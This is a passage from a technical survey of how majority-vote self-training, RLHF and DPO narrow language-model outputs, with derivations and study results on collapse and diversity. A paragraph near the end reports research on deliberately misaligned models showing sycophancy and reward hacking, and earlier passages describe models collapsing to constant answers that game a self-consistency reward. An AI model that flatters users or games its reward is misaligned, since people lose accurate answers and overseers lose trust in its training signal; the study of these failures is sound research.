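The size of the misdirection depends on how vectors add. If n gradients have equal length ℓ, and the average cosine between two of them is ρ, their sum has length

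$$\ell\sqrt{n\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}.$$

With ρ = 0, the length of the summed gradients grows with the square root of n. With any positive ρ, it eventually grows in proportion to n. For example, if each gradient has length 1 and ρ = 0, a hundred gradients add up to a length of 10, and ten thousand add up to 100. If the average cosine ρ is 0.022, the totals are about 18 and 1,490.

Suppose a share ε of the questions have wrong labels, and the errors are as long as the true-label gradients. Then

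$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon n-1)\rho_{\text{error}}}{1+(n-1)\rho_{\text{true}}}.$$

Larger batches dilute unrelated errors but not shared ones. With 30% wrong labels and ρ_true = 0.022, unrelated errors give R = 0.21 in a batch of 256 questions and 0.04 in a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as well aligned with one another as the true gradients are, R is 0.35 at 256 questions and 0.30 at 10,000.

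In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the true-label gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The corresponding averages for the majority-vote errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002. Random rewards gave averages of similar size, so Wilson and colleagues could not detect a shared direction in the errors.

### Comparing the two updates

Even two true-label updates don't agree perfectly if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and measured the cosine between the vote's update on one half and the true-label update on the other. They divided it by the geometric mean of two other cosines, one between the vote's updates on the two halves and one between the true-label updates on the two halves. This corrects for sampling only some questions, so the result estimates the cosine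 for a very large batch. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

| Model | True labels against true labels | Vote against true labels | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
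| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

On all five models, the gradient from the majority vote pointed in the same direction as the gradient from true labels, within measurement error. The comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, because true labels give no gradient there. On Qwen3-4B-Base, that removed 92 of 256 questions. A vote can still reward a wrong answer on a question the model never solves, and including these questions raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine hardly changed (0.985), so the gradient they added had no consistent direction either.

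Wilson and colleagues then corrupted true labels in two ways. In the first, they flipped each reward at random with probability ε, which gives a right response an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one ε. The difference is 1 − 2ε, so the expected update keeps its direction but is scaled by this difference. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original size. In the second, they flipped the same share of rewards by a rule that applied to every question, marking the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right.

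| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At a 30% error rate, the length-based rule turned the update slightly against the true labels, while random flips did not change its direction. On the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong and had a corrected cosine of 0.997. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a set of labels will mislead a model. A rule that prefers long or short answers does more damage than a much larger number of unrelated mistakes.

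### What true labels still add

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with majority-vote labels and once with true labels, and tested both versions on MATH-500 after 20 steps. The accuracy of a single response rose by 23.7 points with vote labels and 26.2 with true labels, while the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose by 2.6 and 9.9 points, respectively. If the vote had moved the model in the right direction at every step, the two runs should have produced the same result.

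Vote labels thus produced about nine-tenths of the improvement in single responses but only a quarter of the improvement in the vote. The second figure matters more for minority answers, since a vote becomes more accurate only when correct answers overtake incorrect majorities.

Some correct minority answers did overtake wrong majorities. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the benchmark's 134 hardest problems. After training on votes, the majority was right on 13 of those 66 (20%) and wrong on 3 of the other 68 (4%). Comparing two halves of the same set of samples gave chance rates of 7% for flips from wrong to right and 13% for flips from right to wrong, so the gains exceeded chance and the losses did not. The model had not trained on these problems, so the figures show how training affects problems outside the training set. On the training problems, wrong majorities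 gained a larger share of the votes when the model trained on vote labels, as the gap between the vote reward and actual accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points. With true labels, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points.

After ten training steps, at least one of 64 responses was correct on 86.2% of the hardest problems with vote labels and 85.5% with true labels, so the tests don't show correct answers disappearing altogether. But the slow losses of the extinction window would hardly be visible after so few steps.

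Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain why the runs diverge. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly narrow the gap, so chance errors within a batch are probably not the cause. They also checked whether errors from different steps pointed in a similar direction. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of two steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-label gradients, so the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated ones would. A small shared component like this could matter over hundreds of steps, but their runs lasted only 26.

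### Collapse in longer runs

Longer training runs can fail in ways that can't be predicted from the vote on any single question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. When trained on MATH or old AIME problems, the model matched the peak accuracy of one trained on true labels. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 competition problems, it improved just as fast at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got worse. Its best score was about 75% of the final score with true labels. Performance eventually declined in a similar way on MATH when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

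When accuracy fell, the vote reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 did not prevent this shift. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every question with 1 and some incoherent text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by five (there are eight), it wrote "espionage" and the answer 1.

A model that answers 1 to every question always matches its own majority vote, so it earns the full reward. In a case from April 2026, a model began answering 0 to every science question while its written reasoning still reached the right result. The vote counts only the final answer, so the reward doesn't depend on whether that answer follows from the reasoning.

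He and colleagues tested five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per question. They found a rise followed by a fall in nearly every setting. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The number of training problems made a bigger difference. Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step, on a subset of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems were stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. In three repetitions with different random seeds, training on 32 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 always did.

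This is the opposite of what we would expect if repetition were the danger, since each problem came up 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. Shafayat and colleagues base their explanation on training with just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to a question every time, and the reward stops producing a gradient. A large set still has questions on which the samples disagree, so the pressure to agree continues. By their account, giving the same answer to every question eventually becomes easier for the model than becoming consistent on each one.

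A model that always gave the same answer to a given question, but a different answer to each question, would also earn the full reward. The reward alone therefore can't explain why the answers converge across questions.

### A model of the shared drift

Ding (2026) offers a mathematical explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Each question in the model has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the policy gives plus with probability p. Training takes three samples and rewards those that agree with the majority. Each rewarded plus raises the log-odds of plus, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1 − p, and each rewarded minus lowers it by p.

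Three pluses occur with probability p³ and three minuses with probability (1 − p)³. When the vote splits two to one, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. The average change in z, which Ding calls the drift, is therefore

$$F=p^3(1-p)-(1-p)^3p=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The drift is zero at p = ½, positive above it and negative below it, so a question left to itself sharpens. The drift is strongest, at about 0.096, when the majority answer has 79% of the probability, and fades as the model becomes certain. (These figures are for REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. GRPO multiplies the drift by √2 in this case and leaves its shape alone.)

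Now let N questions share a parameter v:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Here u_i applies only to question i, and λ sets how strongly v affects every question. In a language model, v might represent a preference for a particular number or for short answers. Suppose the model answers plus 60% of the time on half the questions and minus 60% of the time on the other half. The drifts are +0.048 and −0.048, so their effects on v cancel.

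Suppose chance then shifts every log-odds up by 0.2. The probabilities of plus become 64.7% and 44.9%, and the drifts become +0.067 and −0.025. The upward drift is now larger, so v rises further. If the probabilities had started at 95% and 5% instead, the same shift would have produced drifts of +0.036 and −0.050, and v would fall back. A shared shift grows while the model is undecided on the questions, with p between 21% and 79%, and shrinks once it is confident.

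Whether a model collapses depends on a race. Each question comes up once per pass through the data, so doubling the number of questions doubles the number of steps each one needs to make up its mind. The shared parameter moves at every step, so it has twice as long to grow. Ding derives a critical number of questions, above which the shared parameter wins and every question ends with the same answer:

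$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\left[F_{\max}/F(a)\right]}.$$

Here, δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the shift, a is how strongly each question leans toward its preferred answer at the start, and F_max is the peak drift of 0.096.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial lean of 62%, the threshold was about 536 questions. Below it, each question settled on its own majority, but above it, the vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Raising λ, the strength of the shared parameter, from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 questions to 60. When every question started with more than 79% on one answer, no question changed its answer in any run, including much larger and longer ones.

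The model also allows for helpful sharing, in which greater certainty about one question increases certainty in the existing answers to the others. When this sharing was strong enough, it prevented collapse at every size Ding simulated.

Some experiments suggest that majority-vote training is less likely to collapse when a language model's answers are more consistent at the start. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse in three passes over the easiest third of the DAPO dataset, where the model was already more consistent. In experiments by He et al., a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions stayed stable, while a less certain base model of the same size collapsed by step 200.

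### The small-Transformer test

Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. Each network saw six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on true labels, then on its own majority votes. Across 924 runs, Ding varied the network's design, its initial confidence and the number of questions.

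In an ordinary network, collapse became more common as the number of questions grew. In one configuration, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Ding then built a version whose output had to reverse when the two halves of the input swapped places, so no parameter could push all answers the same way. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs, but after Ding added back a strong shared bias, it collapsed in 335 of 336. Because the networks were otherwise alike, this is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse, at least on this task.

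The theory was much worse at predicting individual outcomes. A simulation based on measurements of each untrained network correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. In one configuration, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared direction, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The simulation ranked riskier runs above safer ones fairly well, but it underestimated the average chance of collapse, predicting 46% when the actual rate was 71%. One reason is that training changes how strongly questions affect one another, while the theory treats this as fixed.

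Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The simulated threshold of 536 questions looks close to He and colleagues' boundary between 128 and 512, but Ding chose λ rather than measuring it, and another choice would have put the threshold in the thousands. The simulation supports a mechanism and the direction of its effects, but developers can't yet use it to determine how many questions are safe.

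Rewarding a balance between plus and minus answers across the batch worked in the simulations but failed in the network. It stopped the network from giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another rule that kept the answers balanced and was unrelated to the task. Checking that a model's answers remain varied would not have caught this failure.

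### When errors add up

Wrong votes do little harm if their errors are specific to each question, because the errors largely cancel in the shared parameters. But errors with a common direction accumulate. Wilson and colleagues observed the first case early in training, when their model had seen fewer than 7,000 of 29,000 problems. Ding models how the second case can develop from leanings that at first cancel across questions. Because each vote uses few samples, the leanings don't cancel completely, and the small remainder shifts the model that produces the next votes. While many questions are undecided, this shift makes those votes more alike, and errors that began as unrelated acquire a common direction.

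If this feedback causes the collapse, labels that stay fixed should prevent it. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes once, from the untrained model, and trained on those. This was much more stable than training on fresh votes and performed about as well. But when Wilson and colleagues used the untrained model's majority answers to score their model's responses at step 20, those labels delivered 63% of the true-label step, compared with 98% for fresh votes, even though the fixed labels were nearly as accurate.

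The two theories differ on how much larger batches would help. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common signal overtakes question-specific noise at around 37 to 66 questions per batch, depending on the model. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step and He and colleagues used 32, so larger batches might have helped. In Ding's simulations, a batch 16 times larger raised the critical number of questions only from 355 to 765, which would delay the problem but not remove it. Measuring how well the errors align during a run that collapses would help settle this, but Wilson and colleagues stopped too early to do so, and Ding measured small networks.

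Some of a model's errors lean in the same direction before training begins. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to do worst where one misconception affects many questions, because each wrong vote then reinforces the wrong answers to the other questions. A correct minority answer would be most at risk there, since training on the rest of the batch would also make it less likely.

A model's habits can also extend across many questions. In June 2026, Africa and Mani reported testing seven consistency-training methods, which reward a model for agreeing with itself, on 108 deliberately misaligned models. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) increased, while reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) decreased. Both habits can appear on many prompts, so knowing that a fault is widespread isn't enough to predict whether consistency training will strengthen it.

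## Learning from human preferences

A majority-vote reward treats the most common answer among the model's own samples as correct, so the labels shift as the model changes. In RLHF, people make the judgements, usually before reinforcement learning starts, and the model can't change the majority by changing its own answers. People also judge matters of taste and opinion, which can't have an answer key. A minority answer on such a question may be what a large share of people want.

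### From paired choices to a policy

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe RLHF in three steps. First, raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Second, the developer fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers A to B with probability

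$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Third, the developer trains the policy to earn a high score, subject to a KL penalty.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. If d is the difference r(A) − r(B), the developer maximises the average log-likelihood of the choices, 0.6 log σ(d) + 0.4 log(1 − σ(d)). The derivative with respect to d is 0.6 − σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.6, so the best fit is d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. For any share p who prefer A, the best difference is ln(p/(1 − p)). The scores therefore still preserve the split exactly at the end of the second step.

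The third step changes the split. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so the odds of A against B become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, the odds are 1.5 and A gets 60%, the same share as among the raters. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or 57.7, and A gets 98.3%. Slocum and colleagues prove the same result in a different form, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), which also gives odds of 57.7 (0.6¹⁰/0.4¹⁰). They put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so developers typically raise the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

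| Raters who prefer A | A's probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.2% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every score is equivalent to halving β. The reference policy also still matters at moderate settings. If it gave A a probability of only 10%, the 60% majority would raise A to 86.5% at β = 0.1, rather than 98.3%.

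When the majority is narrow, a preference reward favors it less strongly than a majority-vote reward, which is the same for a majority of 51% as for one of 99%. At β = 0.1, one full update on the majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The same update on the preference reward multiplies them by 57.7 if the majority is 60% of raters, and by 1.5 if it is 51%.

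Slocum and colleagues give an example of how the sharpening could hurt reasoning. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, and a hard problem can be solved only with coordinates. If the policy kept the 60:40 split, ten attempts would have a 99.4% chance of including a coordinate solution. At the optimum for β = 0.1, with a reference policy that uses both methods equally often, the chance would be 15.8%.

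Whether the sharpening is a fault depends on why the raters split. They may disagree firmly, they may all be nearly indifferent but lean slightly towards A, or A may be plainly better and 40% of the choices may be mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model treats these cases alike. In the last case, sharpening removes noise much as a majority vote does, and a policy that reproduced the raters' split would reproduce their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preferences from Anthropic, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error.

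### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. What remains is a loss on the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l, which the developer can minimise directly:

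$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

If 60% of the choices favour A over B, the average loss is lowest when the expression in brackets, calculated for A against B, equals 0.405. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the trained model again chooses A 98.3% of the time.

This assumes many choices between the same two responses. If a dataset records only one choice for each pair, the chosen response has an observed share of 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. The same is true of a reward model. Either method learns that opinion is split 60:40 only by generalising across many similar pairs. A model that memorises its pairs will treat each rater's choice as unanimous.

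### The optimiser, the raters and the pooling

The exponent 1/β comes from the optimiser and would narrow the policy even if the raters were flawless. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is the target developers set, so better optimisation would only reach a collapsed policy more reliably. In mode collapse, a model concentrates its outputs on one or a few responses where several would be acceptable. The KL penalty averages over the trained policy's responses, and some researchers have proposed averaging over the reference policy's responses instead. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, either version can have concentrated optima under common rewards and penalty weights.

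Under this formula, a model's responses can end up concentrated in two ways. If two responses differ in reward, a small β magnifies the difference. If they have the same reward, training preserves the ratio of their probabilities, so a model that starts with 90% on one good solution and 10% on another, equally good one keeps that split.

The first route also applies to whole viewpoints. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if every response from one perspective scores at least Δ higher than every response from another, the odds of the higher-scoring perspective relative to the other grow by a factor of at least exp(Δ/β). If Δ is 0.405, the score gap for a 60% majority, and β is 0.1, the factor is again at least 57.7, however many responses each side has.

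A second source of narrowing is the raters' taste for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Here r_true is the response's real quality, and α measures how much raters favour text that the reference model finds likely. Substituting this into the KL optimum gives

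$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta\big).$$

When α is above zero, training changes the original proportions of equally good responses. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses, by comparing responses with equal scores for correctness. They got 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. If the first estimate is accurate, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 give an exponent of 6.7, which turns a 60:40 split between two equally good responses into 94:6. Some of the effect may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, because equally correct responses can still differ in how well they read.

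The third source is pooling people who disagree for different reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's values, circumstances or understanding of the task. The paper shows that fitting one score to such mixed choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others in paired comparisons.

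The majority's favourite can lose a Borda count. Suppose raters compare a brief, a medium and a long answer, each pair equally often. Sixty per cent are in a hurry and rank them brief, medium, long. The other 40% want detail and rank them medium, long, brief.

| Answer | Ranked first by | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60% | 60% | 1.24 | 4.5% |
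| Medium | 40% | 70% | 1.55 | 95.5% |
| Long | 0% | 20% | 0 | under 0.0001% |

The medium answer wins because nobody ranks it last, and the optimiser then magnifies a score difference of 0.3 into near-certainty. So with more than two responses, RLHF favours what most people find acceptable, rather than simply following the majority, and penalises an answer that some raters love and others rank last. Slocum and colleagues extend their formula to many responses by using the share of people who rank each one first, but they assume that a single set of scores can explain everyone's choices. That assumption fails here, and their formula would have picked the brief answer.

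The three sources call for different remedies. A larger β limits the optimiser's sharpening, but it also keeps the policy closer to the reference, which loses some of the improvement developers want. It doesn't change which answer the pooled scores favour. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind fixes none of the three, since all of them would remain even with unlimited data.

### Where post-training loses variety

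Researchers have measured several kinds of variety, including variety in wording, opinion and reasoning. Two summaries can make the same point in different words, two replies to a political question can take opposite sides in similar words, and two proofs can reach the same result through different steps. Losing varied wording may be harmless, but losing an opinion or a line of reasoning can remove a useful minority answer.

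In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of RLHF with training only by imitation. RLHF made summaries less varied by several measures of wording and meaning, both between samples for one text and across different texts. On instruction following, they found no meaningful difference in variety. RLHF models coped better than imitation-only models when the test inputs differed from the training data.

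*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) looks for when the loss occurs by following three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The Think version first imitates about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct version starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, imitates about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then goes through the same last two stages. The RL-Zero version skips SFT and DPO.

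Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured variety as the average distance between the vectors. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
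| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Imitation caused most of the loss in both versions, before any preference training. DPO removed a further 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little left to lose. Instruct's −38 is a net figure, because that version started with Think's 62-point loss and then recovered part of it.

The preference data also came largely from models, not human raters. Some pairs combined a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, and a GPT model judged other pairs. The 23-point drop is therefore evidence about DPO as an optimiser, and it can't show that human majorities crowded out minorities.

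On a story-writing task, Think's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An LLM judge still preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a reader who wants only one story is better off with Think.

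Think lost the most variety on PRISM, which covers contested topics (78%), and TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions (79%). Distance in meaning is a rough guide to opinion because a sentence and its negation can have similar vectors, so Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects contradictions between answers. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's no longer did. Think may have kept several opinions or may just be inconsistent, and this measure can't distinguish between the two.

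Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again using only correct answers and calculated how much of the drop in variety remained. About 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On the two programming benchmarks, 38% and under 10% remained, so most of the lost variety there came from removing wrong programs.

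They argue that the remaining narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. On grade-school mathematics, a majority vote over 16 answers improved the base model by 24 points and Think by 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and could gain at most seven points. Two versions that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra offer a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. The version that gained 7 was Think with its written reasoning switched off, an unusual condition that may have hurt it in other ways.

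On nearly all tasks, switching off the reasoning did not restore variety, though it cut accuracy by as much as 32% on the harder ones. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the trained weights, not in the reasoning before the answer. However, they discarded the reasoning text before measuring variety, so two answers reached by different reasoning could count as the same.

Slocum and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B with standard DPO and another with a variant that rewards a wider spread of responses, then sampled 128 solutions per problem. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but the variant found a correct solution more often on the hardest ones. This is indirect evidence that standard DPO had made some useful reasoning approaches too rare.

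### Whether a model can still take the other side

A narrow default would matter less if users could ask for another view and get it. Dierking and colleagues tested this with CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable options, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The dilemmas cover six cultural values, one of which is individualism versus collectivism. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested each copy on questions it had not seen, including questions about work and family, two topics left out of training.

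GPT-4.1 mini was trained with SFT and DPO, Llama-3.1 with SFT and RLHF, and Gemma-4 with SFT. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions well before finishing the first pass through the data. DPO and RLHF also made the trained side more dominant, and the effect grew as the KL penalty weakened.

To measure steerability, Dierking and colleagues described one side's principle in the prompt and told the model to answer by it. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for each side. The untrained models usually did, but steerability fell as training went on and was close to zero in the final Llama SFT checkpoints. When steering failed, the model gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt asked for.

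When asked only which option matched a given principle, the models failed on most of the same questions, so resistance to switching sides was mostly not the problem. Dierking and colleagues then gave the final Llama checkpoints a little extra training on such matching questions, without instructing them to adopt either side. Matching accuracy and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default answer changed little. This quick recovery suggests that the model had lost access to the other view but kept the knowledge behind it, although some of the gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt.

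The multiple-choice test makes the loss look more complete than it was. It compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, but Dierking and colleagues trained the open models on whole sentences. After RLHF, the two letters together accounted for less than 40% of the probability in most setups, and after SFT they accounted for almost none in three runs, so the comparison sometimes reflects only a small part of the model's behaviour. Steerability declined later in free writing, where some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it. Dierking and colleagues also ran each setup only once.

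The experiment measures variety of opinion when the preference signal is deliberately one-sided. In the main DPO and RLHF runs, every preference pointed the same way, so the results don't show that a 60% majority among real raters would do the same damage.

### Models that vary too much

Training can also leave a model more varied than the people it is meant to imitate. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to one question coincide. For a distribution p this collision probability is C(p) = Σp², and they divide the model's value by the human one:

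$$R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}.$$

If people split 70:30 on a question, their collision probability, the chance that two random answers match, is 0.58. A model that splits 90:10 has a collision probability of 0.82. R is the model's collision probability divided by people's, so here it is 1.41 and the model is too uniform. If the model splits 50:50 instead, its collision probability is 0.50 and R is 0.86, which means it is too varied.

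A matching R doesn't guarantee that opinions match. If people split 70:30 on a question and a model splits 30:70, R is exactly 1 even though the majority is reversed. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of answers in their survey experiments.

One study fine-tuned two Gemma and two Qwen models, which had already been trained to follow instructions, on answers to three large social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, meaning their answers were too uniform. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started between 0.99 and 1.10.

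A small amount of data made that fourth model worse, and its ratio on the American General Social Survey reached 2.22. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. The median share of probability that would have to move to match the human answers also fell, from 32–76% to 6–11%.

Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of generated programs with that of accepted human solutions to the same problems. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers and both Gemma models were less varied, with median ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1. The comparison included any generated program that parsed as Python, even if it was incorrect, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from errors.

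Their mathematics explains how the error can go either way. If b is the average difference between the fitted model's probabilities and the target's over many training runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-1=\frac{\text{variance between runs}+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)}.$$

The first two terms are never negative, so they push towards uniformity. The third is negative when the model puts too little probability on the target's common answers. In the 50:50 example, b is (−0.2, +0.2), so the squared term is 0.08 and the third term is −0.16. Their sum accounts for the drop from 0.58 to 0.50. Small networks trained from scratch on very little data put too little probability on common answers because they began by spreading it over the whole vocabulary. With more data, most became too uniform instead.

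Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of KL(p‖q), the divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that has learned its target well must therefore have about the right variety. The bound is useful for a one-word survey answer but weak for long text, because the divergence adds up over every token. Once the total reaches 1, the bound is uninformative.

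This result is consistent with the large losses of variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in Olmo 3, even though the two studies seem to disagree. Imitation moves the variety of a model's outputs toward that of its training data, and the answers of thousands of survey respondents vary much more than the outputs of two related teacher models.

The optimum of the preference-training objective differs from the human distribution. Skobelev and colleagues therefore split the total error into the distance from the trained policy to the optimum and the distance from the optimum to the human distribution. More data can shrink the first distance but not the second. When raters split 60:40, the collision probability (the chance that two independent draws match) is 0.52 for humans and 0.97 for the optimum at β = 0.1, so even a perfectly trained policy would be too uniform by 0.45.

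## Reward for answers checked against the truth

Under a majority vote or a preference model, a correct answer can lose because most samples or raters disagree with it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this by using an answer key or a set of tests to score each response 1 or 0. If models trained this way still stop producing some correct answers, some of the narrowing under consensus rewards probably has a cause other than consensus.

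When most responses in a group agree on a wrong answer, GRPO makes a rare correct response less likely if the reward is a majority vote, and more likely if the reward comes from an answer key. So with an answer key, a correct answer can become less likely only because another correct answer becomes more likely, because of chance in sampling, or because of training on other questions.

### Competition among correct solutions

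Many questions have several correct solutions. Two proofs can use different methods, and many different programs can pass the same tests. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that expected reward is indifferent to how a model divides its probability among them. Without a KL penalty, the objective is just the total probability of correct responses:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y|x)=Z.$$

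A policy that always gives the same correct solution scores 1, and so does one that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred correct solutions. The course of training determines which one a developer gets.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out that course for a very simple policy, with one parameter per outcome and infinitely small training steps. If outcome i has probability p_i and reward r_i, and the average reward is r̄, then

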